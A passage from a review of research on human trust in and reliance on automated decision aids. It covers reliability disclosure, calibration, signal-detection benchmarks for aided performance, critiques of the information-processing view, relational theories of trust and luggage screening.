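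The choice of figure may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether disclosing an aid's reliability helps. Du and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2009) found a benefit from telling people the positive predictive value (PPV) of a system for telling friend from foe. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), who in effect gave people a hit rate, found no sign of a benefit. But the choice of figure cannot be the whole explanation, because Fletcher and colleagues (2017) showed people how likely each sonar return was to be a target, a kind of predictive value, and those people became no better at telling targets from noise.

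The different figures changed how much people relied on the detector's silence but had no significant effect on trust ratings. If the figures affected reliance only through trust, trust should have changed too. Du and colleagues suspect that a single rating is too crude to register the difference. Alternatively, people may have used the figures to decide when to check without changing their general opinion of the detector.

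### Learning reliability from experience

Most operators have to learn how reliable a machine is by using it. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues (2021) had people classify ships with automated advice. In one experiment the advice switched between high and low reliability, and in another its reliability dropped by varying amounts and then returned to a high level. People's estimates of the advice's reliability were inaccurate at first. In *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice*, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) also found that estimates lag behind changes in reliability.

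*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, by Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), may explain this learning. They modelled how people decide whether to consult and follow an automated assistant during a visual search with drones. Their model uses instance-based learning, in which a person remembers individual past encounters and bases each new decision on the ones that come to mind. People's estimates would then lag behind a change because most of the cases they remember predate it.

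Early failures can be especially hard to overcome. Lee and See cite a 1998 experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis on traffic information for drivers. People who began with an unreliable system trusted and used it less, even after it improved. Lee and See, like Gao and Lee, attribute such effects to people avoiding a system they distrust. A small difference in initial trust could therefore lead one person to always use the automation and another to abandon it.

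A more recent online experiment by Canadian researchers suggests that avoidance is not the only cause. Participants saw 300 patterns of blue and orange squares and, after an aid gave its advice, decided which colour was more common in each. Over six blocks of trials, the aid's reliability rose in ten-point steps from 50% (chance) to 100% for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. Trust fell in both groups. The people whose aid was improving trusted it less and less, even though they could not avoid seeing its advice on every trial.

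Participants never learned whether the advice had been correct. The patterns were 51% one colour and 49% the other, so they had little evidence that the aid had improved. They could compare the aid only with their own judgement, which may also be why its reliability had more influence on the trust of people who were confident in that judgement.

In a follow-up, the aid started at 70% reliability, and trust rose over the first four blocks of trials before levelling off. The researchers recommended that designers release an aid only once it is about 70% reliable. That threshold may depend on the task. Lee and See collected estimates of the reliability below which trust falls steeply, and these range from 60 to 90%. The follow-up group was also recruited separately, and in the first block it trusted its 70% aid less than the original group had trusted one that was no better than chance.

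### Does better calibration improve performance?

Advocates of calibration as a design goal expect it to reduce misuse and disuse, and so help people perform better. In 2015 Merritt, Lee and colleagues tested this with an aid whose reliability either rose from 80% to 95% in steps of five percentage points or fell by the same steps. They found that calibration had little association with how well people did the task or how many of the aid's failures they detected.

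The Canadian experiment supports the same conclusion. In the group whose aid improved from 50% reliability, participants became more accurate as their trust fell, so they must have been using advice from an aid they said they trusted less. In the group whose aid started at 70%, trust followed reliability much more closely, but participants' accuracy stayed between 80 and 85% even when the aid was perfect and they could have been right every time by copying it.

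A 1993 experiment challenges the related assumption that trusting people are more likely to miss failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. Lee and See report that when the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores detected only 18.7%. They suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, as some research on trust between people has found. The result is evidence against blaming missed failures on a trusting personality. It is much weaker evidence about calibration, because the questionnaire did not measure how much people trusted the particular machine they used or whether that trust was calibrated.

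Merritt and colleagues' result is a more serious problem, but there is reason to expect it in some tasks, because calibration can improve performance only if it changes what people decide. In the luggage example, an operator who is right 75% of the time alone should always follow an aid whose accuracy varies between 80 and 95%, and gains nothing from knowing its current accuracy. Errors in trust do more harm when the aid is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the operator, who then has to tell which. An average rating does not measure that ability, so a weak correlation between such ratings and performance does not show that the ability is useless. Some critics go further and argue that calibration is the wrong goal altogether.

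Performance can also improve without any attempt to correct trust. Lee and See describe an experiment from 1996 in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. Ten minutes of doing the monitoring manually substantially improved their later detection of the automation's failures. The manual period may have lowered their trust or reminded them what to look for.

Lee and See's advice was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommended showing operators the automation's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation, which would help with the judgement needed in the luggage example. They also suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes produce better results than a more capable one, if operators understood it well enough to know when to depend on it.

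## How close people come to the best use of an aid, 2002 to 2024

In a detection task, researchers can calculate the best performance a person and an aid could achieve together. They can then measure how far people fall short of it, which they cannot do with a trust rating.

### Choosing oneself over a better aid

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and several colleagues had students look for a soldier in about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, an army base. Each photograph appeared for about three-quarters of a second. About half contained a camouflaged soldier, who was easier to see in some than in others. A computer aid, which the experimenters called a contrast detector, also indicated whether each photograph contained a soldier.

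*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a version in which students answered before they saw the aid's verdict. At the end, some of the students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who knew that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. When students in one experiment explained their choice, nearly a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves.

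This is a clear case of disuse, but a student who was wrong on 20% of the photographs and whose aid was wrong on 10% would lose only 50 cents on average by making this choice. Some students may have been happy to give up that much to be judged on their own work.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared automated aids with human ones in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), which reports three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students rated the automated aid more favourably than the human one, yet they were more likely to disuse it. The researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", in which they expect a machine to make almost no errors and so judge it harshly when it makes one.

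*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies in which students trusted an aid at first but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it err. Telling students why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted, so the explanation did not necessarily improve calibration.

The result seemed to reverse when students saw the aid's verdict before answering. In that version, the aid was right 60, 75 or 90% of the time. Whatever its reliability, students erred 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. However, anyone who uses an imperfect aid well will err more often when the aid is wrong. At those rates, students with the 90% reliable aid would have erred about 14% of the time overall,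 compared with 10% if they had copied it, so by that standard they depended on it too little.

### The 70% figure

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to establish how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid, from 20 studies (a later review counts 16). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain the method in *Separation Management*. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2, because the aid was also significantly better or worse than another aid in the same study.

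Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability, the share of the aid's verdicts that were correct. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variance in the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%), which suggested that people would usually do better without an aid less reliable than that.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which needed a standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. They used effect sizes instead of statistical significance, because significance also depends on sample size. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the break-even point at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72% and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variance.

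Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm from an aid, and both were gauge-monitoring experiments from Dixon and Wickens's laboratory. Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a break-even point without these two. The other results varied widely. An aid that was 67% reliable greatly improved visual search performance, while an 80% reliable one gave drone operators no benefit.

The 70% figure is a reasonable warning that a poor aid can take up more of a busy operator's attention than it saves. It does not work as a pass-or-fail standard, partly because it ignores the base rate. In one study in the analysis, an aid was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of the signals. Signals made up about 5% of cases, so a device that never gave an alarm would have been about as reliable.

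The air traffic software shows a related problem. Its reliability depended on how many aircraft pairs the analysts counted as correct rejections when the pairs were never in conflict. It was above the whole confidence interval for the break-even point if they counted many such pairs, and below it if they counted none.

The 70% threshold also does not account for the operator's own skill. If signals occur in half the cases and the aid's criterion is neutral, 70% reliability corresponds to a d′ of 1.05. Such an aid could raise an operator who is right 60% of the time to 72% at best, but one who is right 93% of the time only to 94%. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, warned that the threshold came from very different studies and needed further examination before anyone applied it to finding and identifying targets.

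### Seven ways to combine two judgements

Bartlett and McCarley used a more exact benchmark. They calculated what each person could achieve with an aid under seven rules and compared these predictions with what the person achieved.

Their participants, recruited at Flinders University in Australia, decided whether images of random orange and blue dots were mainly orange or mainly blue. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The aid was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3), as the instructions stated. Participants saw the aid's verdict before each image, and after answering they learned whether they had been right. After some practice, they judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid.

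Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments and analysed data from 36 people in each. In one, the aid gave only the colour. In the other two, it also displayed a number showing the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14".

The most efficient rule is optimal weighting, in which the person averages the aid's evidence with their own and gives more weight to the more sensitive source. If the two sources err independently, the result is

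d′(pair) = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)²]

Participants in the experiment that introduced the task had a d′ of about 2.0 on their own. With an aid whose d′ is 3.0, the ideal combined d′ is √(4 + 9), or 3.61.

The table gives the d′ that each rule would produce for this person and aid if both had neutral criteria. Orange counts as the signal. The last column shows how far the rule's predictions were above or below people's actual d′, averaged over all three experiments.

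| Rule | How the pair decides | d′ in the example | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weight each source by its sensitivity | 3.61 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Weight both equally, giving (d′(person) + d′(aid))/√2 | 3.54 | +0.92 |
| Best contingent criteria | Use the ideal criterion after each verdict | 3.27 | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if both judge it blue | 3.09 | +0.46 |
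| Best decides | Always follow the more sensitive of the two | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | If they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.90 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | If they disagree, toss a coin | 2.42 | −0.27 |

The two weighting rules need the aid's evidence as a number, while the others need only its verdict. For probability matching and the coin flip, the pair's hit rate is

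H(pair) = R × H(aid) + (1 − R) × H(person)

where R is the chance of following the aid in a disagreement (0.93 or 0.5). The false-alarm rate follows the same formula, and d′ comes from the two rates as usual.

People did better than the coin flip and came closest to probability matching. They judged about 84% of the images correctly without the aid and 90% with it. Copying the aid would have given 93%, and ideal weighting about 96%. The students tested by Wiczorek and colleagues also did worse than the cue alone.

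Showing participants numbers for the strength of the aid's evidence gave no detectable benefit. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that displayed the numbers and by 0.55 in the one that did not. In one of the experiments with numbers, participants also received points for correct answers, which made no clear difference. Bartlett and McCarley point out that people could have used the numbers without any calculation, by following the aid when its number was high and overruling it otherwise. They suspect that people ignored the numbers to save effort.

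### Half the ideal shift

People's d′ was close to the prediction for probability matching, but they were probably not using that rule, because it would have made them agree with the aid much more often than they did. Bartlett and McCarley estimated an average criterion of −0.54 after the aid indicated orange and 0.60 after it indicated blue. The best values were −1.19 and 1.19, so people shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have.

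Converting the criteria into a probability, q, shows the same result in terms of trust. For someone with a d′ of 2, the criteria imply that they treated the aid as if it were right about 75% of the time. But the instructions gave the true figure, 93%, and the feedback after every trial was consistent with it.

Another account fitted the data equally well. In it, people who disagree with the aid follow it at a fixed rate, which differs from person to person. But this account fitted only if the individual rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency, and tentatively preferred the account in which people shift their criteria too little. People who shift their criteria should overrule an aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas people who follow it at a fixed rate should overrule it equally often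 however strong their evidence is.

People shift their criterion too little when signals become more common or the consequences of errors change, even when no machine is involved. Too small a shift in response to an aid could therefore reflect how people make detection judgements in general, rather than distrust of the aid.

Some evidence suggests that people use help less efficiently when it comes from a machine than when it comes from another person. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. This agrees with Dzindolet's finding that students were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones. But two people who can discuss a case may exchange more than a verdict and a number, so the difference may not come from people's attitudes to machines.

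Ideal performance in these experiments was also higher than it would be with many real aids, because the aid's errors were unrelated to which images people found difficult. If the person's evidence and the aid's were correlated at 0.5, the best possible d′ in the example would fall from 3.61 to 3.06, hardly better than the aid alone.

### Better and worse aids

A follow-up, Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's performance. Yet Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), reports that people came closer to ideal use as the aid got worse. This is because the best use of a nearly useless aid is to ignore it.

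A high efficiency score is weak evidence that someone has judged an aid well. A person with a d′ of 2 who ignores a 60% aid still achieves 97% of the ideal d′, which is only 2.06. If the same person ignores a 96% aid, they achieve only half of the ideal, which is then 4.03.

Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing the format of the aid's cues did not help. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people also used an aid inefficiently when searching for targets in luggage, so the shortfall is not limited to tasks with orange and blue dots.

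All these experiments gave people one task and no way to check the aid against further evidence. Schuler worked out the best strategy for operators who can check the evidence but have another task to do, and found that people's behaviour moved towards it as they received feedback. In later comparisons, people accepted lower detection accuracy to give more attention to a tracking task. An operator who falls short of the ideal for detection may therefore still be using their time well. Schuler cautions that the proposed strategy needs more testing.

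### The operator's own contribution

Douer and Meyer asked how much of a joint decision comes from the person. They measured this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A choice that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0. If X is the operator's decision and Y is the aid's verdict, then

contribution = H(X|Y) / H(X)

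Here H is entropy, though elsewhere it stands for the hit rate. H(X) is the uncertainty about the operator's decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the aid's verdict. An operator who always agrees with the aid contributes 0%, and one whose decisions are unrelated to its verdicts contributes 100%. If the aid raises an alarm in half the cases and the operator agrees with 90% of its alarms and 90% of its non-alarms, the operator contributes 47%.

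To test the measure, Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as factory quality inspectors, who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The experimenters gave half the students a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and the other half a sensitivity of 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Every student worked with two aids, one with a sensitivity of 1 and the other with a sensitivity of 2.3.

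| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Contribution with best use | Actual contribution | Best d′ for the pair | Actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Both groups contributed less when the aid was better, as the calculation predicted. The less accurate students with the more accurate aid differed most from the prediction, contributing almost four times as much as they should have. This made their decisions less accurate than the aid's alone, with a d′ of 2.0 against 2.3. Their criteria after an alarm and after silence were 2.0 standard deviations apart, about half the ideal distance of 3.9. The more accurate students with the weaker aid set their criteria the right distance apart, so students fell furthest short of the ideal adjustment when the aid could help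 them most.

The measure records how much the operator influences the decision, whether or not that influence is useful. In the example with 90% agreement, an operator who overruled the aid at random would also score 47%. An operator with a low score may still have been able to manage alone, because two good detectors often reach the same answer independently. A student with a d′ of 2.3 who never looked at the better aid would score about 77%.

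Douer and Meyer concluded that keeping a person in the loop does not ensure that the person contributes much, even when that person formally makes the decision. When an aid is far more accurate than its operator, an operator who uses it well will agree with it nearly every time. If the factory had wanted its less accurate inspectors to contribute more than 12% with the better aid, it would have had to accept worse decisions.

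## Objections to the information-processing view, 2004 to 2024

The formulas for the best use of an aid treat the operator as a component that takes in evidence and the aid's verdict and produces a decision. Some critics doubt that the states of mind researchers attribute to the operator, including trust, are scientific concepts. Others doubt that results from laboratory studies of students apply to real work. A more recent group argues that trust belongs to a relationship between two parties, so a theory of what one party knows will always leave part of it out.

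### Folk models

Suppose a crew fails to notice that the autopilot has changed mode, and an investigator concludes that they had become complacent. If the only evidence for complacency is that they did not check, calling them complacent restates the failure without explaining it.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They also argued that such models are immune to falsification and easy to stretch to situations they were never meant to describe. They recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

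Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), defending trust and two other concepts under attack, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on). Researchers had measured all three through behaviour, physiology and ratings, supplemented by computational models. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, help to predict it, and can be falsified. They also objected that the critics had caricatured their framework for types and levels of automation as "abracadabra".

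The experiments on trust mostly support this reply. Muir predicted that trust in a machine would develop from predictability to faith, but the first data showed the reverse. Chancey and colleagues expected trust to explain the effects of both false alarms and misses, but the data supported this only for false alarms. A critic could answer that only particular hypotheses failed these tests and that the concept of trust would have survived any result, but the same is true of most concepts in psychology. A fairer test is whether trust ratings predict something that the machine's error rate does not. In the experiment by Chancey and colleagues, they did so for compliance.

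Complacency is harder to defend as a concept, because a researcher can't call an operator complacent without knowing how often the operator should have checked the equipment. Moray had already pointed out that it may be best to check reliable equipment only rarely.

Research on detection already follows much of Dekker and Hollnagel's advice, because sensitivity and the criterion describe performance rather than a state of mind. The charge of relabelling applies when researchers interpret too small a shift in the criterion as distrust, or infer trust from dependence alone.

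### The operator as a machine part

Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) again joined as critics, this time of human factors as a field. *The ironies of 'human factors'* traces the field's difficulties to an analogy between people and machines. Engineers already had a powerful vocabulary for how machines work, and it seemed natural to apply it to the people who worked with them. One result was the information-processing metaphor. Because the comparison rests on technological premises, it seldom favours the human, whose variability looks like a defect that training, procedures or more automation should remove.

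Hollnagel and Dekker consider variability indispensable, because the work designers imagine always differs from the work people do. They cite a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams monitoring heart patients with new equipment. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to prepare the display before each operation by plugging in cables, labelling channels, zeroing the sensors and calling up a particular window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

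In the detection experiments, every departure from the best rule counts as a loss. This is correct within those experiments because the experimenters fixed the base rate, the aid's accuracy and the points for each answer. Someone who overrules a 93% accurate aid too often will make more mistakes. But this scoring can't include the value of an operator handling a case that nobody foresaw, because nobody knows the base rate of such a case or how serious an error would be.

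A defender can reply that supervisory control has always treated the operator as more than a detector. The operator also plans, intervenes and learns, and designers keep a supervisor partly to deal with what they did not anticipate. This is a good defence of supervisory control as a description of the job, but a weaker defence of the mathematics of trust, which covers only the part of the job where the possible answers are known in advance.

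### Signallers at work

Almost all the evidence on trust so far comes from simulations, and most of the participants were students. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, instead observed experienced railway signallers in Britain who worked with Automated Route Setting. This system sets train routes from the timetable and decides which train should go first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers seldom turn it off completely, but they often set a route before it can, or disable it on one stretch of track.

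Balfe and colleagues observed eight workstations in four signalling centres. They observed each one three times, always from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so that the signallers being compared would meet nearly the same traffic. They watched 21 men, three of them twice, and recorded every five seconds what each was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
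| Quiet time (not involved in signalling) | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The signallers then rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system, such as "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS". Balfe and colleagues ranked the signallers at each workstation by how much of each activity they did, then compared the answers of those who did the most and the least. They excluded repeat observations and those affected by disruption, which left 19 people.

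Signallers who intervened less reported more overall trust than those who intervened more. They were also more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, that it gave information about its intentions, and that they could rely on it to work as it should. The two groups did not differ on any of the statements about its competence. Signallers with more quiet time found the system easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems.

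Part of this result has a simpler explanation. In the pasteuriser experiments, the machine's faults differed between conditions, but the signallers all used the same system and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions. An opinion that everyone shares can't explain why some people intervene more than others, however important it is to their trust. If half the centres had used an unreliable version, reliability might well have come first.

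The statistical evidence is also weak. The comparison for intervention had eight people in one group and five in the other. The 19 statements and three activities gave 57 comparisons, and about three would reach significance by chance if there were no real differences. Nine reached significance, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but they are a poor basis for ranking one aspect of trust above another. Behaviour also varied for reasons the study could not identify. One signaller worked the same desk on two trouble-free days and intervened far more on one than on the other.

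The study also does not show whether the signallers' interventions were mistakes. Balfe and colleagues describe them as disuse, but a signaller who steps in early may prevent a delay. Most of the signallers considered themselves more competent than the system, and they strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption; they may have been right about both.

The study casts more doubt on another laboratory finding, that operators monitor automation less when they trust it. Trust did not differ significantly between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. The sample was small, so the study may have missed a real difference. But professionals may also keep monitoring because it is their job, however much they trust the automation. The longest any signaller left the desk was just under three minutes.

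These objections are compatible with the information-processing view, since Lee and See's theory already treated information about how a machine works as a basis for trust. But they suggest that experiments which vary only the machine's error rate will miss much of what distinguishes experienced operators from one another.

### When the machine needs help

An alarm depends little on its operator, but a robot searching a damaged building may need a person to identify an object, while the person needs the robot to move the camera. Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink argued in 2013 that trust in such work is a continuing activity, in which people keep exploring what they can depend on the machine to do as circumstances change, so researchers should not look for one stable level of trust.

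In 2014, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues published coactive design, a method based on interdependence between people and machines. Designers using it break a job into small steps and ask, for each step, whether the person or the machine can do it alone and whether the other could help. They then work out what each must be able to see, predict and direct in the other's behaviour for that help to succeed.

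A machine's capability is harder to define when its accuracy depends on how the operator uses it. Suppose a luggage scanner judges 70% of cluttered bags correctly, but 90% if the operator first turns the bag. An operator who expects little of the scanner may not turn the bags, and will find it right 70% of the time. A colleague who expects more and turns the bags will find it right 90% of the time, and both will have accurate beliefs about the performance they get.

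The reply is that designers can publish both of the scanner's accuracy figures. Lee and See had also recommended that trust distinguish among a machine's functions and situations, and "after I turn the bag" is one more situation. This fully answers the objection for a scanner with two fixed accuracies, although it makes the operator's own action part of the information. It works less well when the machine's response depends on what it has learned about the person.

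### Two managers and their ventilators

The engineer Erin Chiou and two co-authors, both named Lee, based what they call a relational view of trust on interdependence. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee contrast it with the information-processing view, which they associate with supervisory control. They write that researchers who take the information-processing view usually measure performance at detecting signals, and try to improve it by changing working conditions, such as workload and interruptions, or the amount, quality or timing of the information the machine provides.

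That description fits the research on alarms better than the pasteuriser experiments, which measured production and the choice between manual and automatic control. But it correctly identifies an assumption they share, that better information is the main remedy for misplaced trust. Chiou and Jessica Lee object that in complex work one party often knows things the other does not, and people must make hard decisions whatever the machine tells them. More information can make things worse if tired operators respond by leaving both the work and the feeling of responsibility to the machine.

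An invented example shows how trust can matter when both parties know every error rate. A person manages intensive care in one hospital, and a software agent manages it in another. Each has a spare ventilator. An alarm warns of coming shortages, and both managers know that 80% of its warnings are true. A manager who lends a ventilator loses 2 points. The borrower gains 5 points if the shortage is real and nothing if it is not, so borrowing after a warning gains 4 points on average. In each round, the agent gets a warning and asks to borrow, and later the person gets a warning and asks to borrow.

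The person's average score per round depends on how the agent behaves:

| The agent's behaviour | If the person lends | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Always lends | 2 | 4 |
| Never lends | −2 | 0 |
| Lends only if the person has just lent | 2 | 0 |

Lending is the better choice only with the last kind of agent. A perfect alarm would raise the value of each loan to 5 points but would not change the best choice in any row. The person needs to know how the agent will treat them, which does not depend on the alarm's accuracy.

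The last row also shows why calibration is a flawed goal. This agent always lends back to someone who always lends to it, and never lends to someone who always refuses. If each person expects what they have seen, both are perfectly calibrated. But the first person and the agent gain 4 points per round between them, while the second person and the agent gain nothing.

### From trust to trusting

Chiou and John Lee therefore reject both maximum trust and calibrated trust as the aim of design in *Trusting Automation* (2023; online 2021). They want machines to support a process of "trusting", in which both parties can influence each other and resolve conflicts between their goals. The ventilators can illustrate the four elements of their framework.

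The decision situation is the structure of choices and consequences that connects the parties. Here, it consists of the possible gains and losses from lending. If lending carried no possible loss, neither manager would have a reason to refuse, and the person would have much less need to trust the agent.

Semiotics is the study of how people interpret signs. When the agent refuses a request, the person has to interpret the refusal, which could mean that the agent serves only its own hospital or that it expects a shortage there tomorrow. The refusal should affect trust differently in the two cases.

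The interaction sequence is the order of events and how often the parties meet. If the two hospitals will never deal with each other again, the person who lends first cannot expect anything in return. An early refusal may also do more damage than a late one, because it can stop the exchange before either side has learned much.

Strategy is how a party chooses its actions with later rounds in mind. The person might risk 2 points on one loan to find out whether the agent reciprocates. This looks like overtrust in an agent with no record if the loan is judged as a single decision, but the possible loss may be small compared with the value of what the person learns for later rounds.

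A supporter of the information-processing view could answer that the person lacks only two numbers, the probability that the agent lends after a loan and the probability that it lends after a refusal. For the agent in the last row, these are fixed at 1 and 0, so trust can be calibrated to them. The habitual refuser is right about the second number but has never tested the first.

This reply works as long as the agent follows a fixed rule. If the agent is also forming an opinion of the person, both probabilities depend on everything the two have done so far, and the person is trying to estimate something that their own behaviour keeps changing. The detection formulas do not cover this case because they assume that the agent does not react to the person.

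In 2019 Sheridan, who did much to establish supervisory control, moved some way towards the critics by suggesting that future automation could model how far it can trust its user, then offer advice or disable some of the controls. The relationship could eventually resemble a formal game with payoffs for both sides, including games in which one party gains by betraying the other's trust, though Sheridan presented no data for this proposal. A payoff table and a record of past behaviour are also information, so the two views may be closer than their names suggest. In *Committing to interdependence*, Razin and Feigh (2021) also tried to connect game theory with research on trust in robots, after the two fields had developed largely in isolation for more than three decades.

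### Experiments with sharing

Chiou and John Lee had tested part of this idea in 2016, with a simulation in which people and a software agent managed hospital resources and could ask each other for help. People reciprocated, sharing more with a cooperative agent than with an uncooperative one. The agents differed in how readily they shared, which hit rates and false-alarm rates do not measure.

A later thesis supervised by John Lee, *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023), compared a machine's competence with its apparent intentions. People explored a planet with an AI teammate in a computer game. The first stage concerned trust in the teammate's performance, and the second concerned trust in its purpose, since the teammate could decide how much power to allocate to the rover they shared. Players showed their trust through ratings and how much they invested in the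 teammate.

In the first study, "Purpose Outweighs Performance," Li concluded that designers need to address violations of trust that concern purpose. In a second study, a voice that sounded more trusting led people to invest more over time. These results are a problem for any theory in which only error rates matter, but less so for Lee and See, who had listed purpose among the things operators need to know about. To distinguish their theory from the relational view, an experiment would have to hold constant what people know about the teammate's purpose and vary how the teammate responds to them.

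### Responsivity

Chiou and Jessica Lee propose making the relational view measurable through responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They give five provisional criteria, which the examples below apply to the agent with the ventilators.

| Criterion | What the machine should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources for its task, and promptly report when it lacks them | Warns that it cannot deliver before evening |
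| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice signals they have missed | Points out a warning the manager has overlooked |
| Collaboration | Make the division of work clear and take the initiative when appropriate | Offers its spare before the manager asks |
| Contextualisation | Follow changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities | Reconsiders a promised loan when local flu cases rise |
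| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first when they conflict with the person's own | Sends a ventilator to the hospital that needs it most |

These criteria can conflict. An agent that puts the needs of both hospitals first will sometimes refuse the manager it works with, and the manager may then trust it less. Anyone combining the criteria into a single score for responsivity would have to decide how much each one counts.

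The criteria began as a list of 15 issues that the project team knew could affect trust. The team then searched the literature, found 2,981 relevant titles and selected 315 for full review. Chiou and Jessica Lee report substantial support for all five criteria and no sign that one was missing. This is a weak test, because the team looked for studies of qualities it already had in mind. One search, for example, combined "adaptability" with "trust" and several words for machines. Finding many such studies shows that researchers are interested in adaptability, but a machine that scores well on the criteria might still not produce better cooperation.

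Chiou and Jessica Lee accept that a useful concept should be testable and falsifiable, much the same demand that Dekker and Hollnagel made of complacency, and acknowledge that this is hard with abstract concepts. When they wrote, they knew of no instrument for assessing responsivity. They planned to turn the criteria into a scoring guide and try it on human participants. Trust ratings, despite their many faults, have been tested on human participants for decades.

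### Where information may be enough

The critics accept much of the older view. Chiou and Jessica Lee see little to debate about the need to process and communicate information, and they want operators to have the right information at the right time. They allow that improving this information may be the best approach in work that mainly requires transparency. They also accept that assigning each task to the person or machine that does it better is suited to well-planned, controlled settings such as early factory production lines.

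Many detection tasks use automation that has no interests of its own and does not respond to how people treat it. A scanner with a fixed criterion, for example, does not change its result because the inspector ignored the last one. Most of the relational framework therefore does not apply to these tasks, and the inspector mainly needs to know how often alarms are true and when they are likely to be wrong.

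The inspectors may suspect that their managers set the scanner's criterion to protect themselves from blame for a missed weapon, even though this meant constant false alarms for everyone else. Telling the inspectors the scanner's error rates would not remove that suspicion.

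## Detection work with AI, from luggage X-rays to checking AI answers, 2020 to 2026

Luggage screening comes close to the task that the detection formulas describe. A bag either contains a prohibited item or does not, and the scanner does not react to the screener. Doctors who read medical images with AI help face a similar choice, though they may have to wait much longer to find out whether they were right. More recently, researchers have applied signal detection theory to people who check the output of AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though this task departs furthest from the formulas' assumptions.

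### Luggage screening

Dangerous items are extremely rare in real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), this rarity makes screeners less inclined to report a threat, so they detect fewer, and it also means they seldom find out how well they are doing. Many airports therefore project stored images of weapons and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and get frequent feedback. Screeners can learn about their own errors from the projected threats, but they can learn about an automated aid's errors only if the aid analyzes the same altered images.

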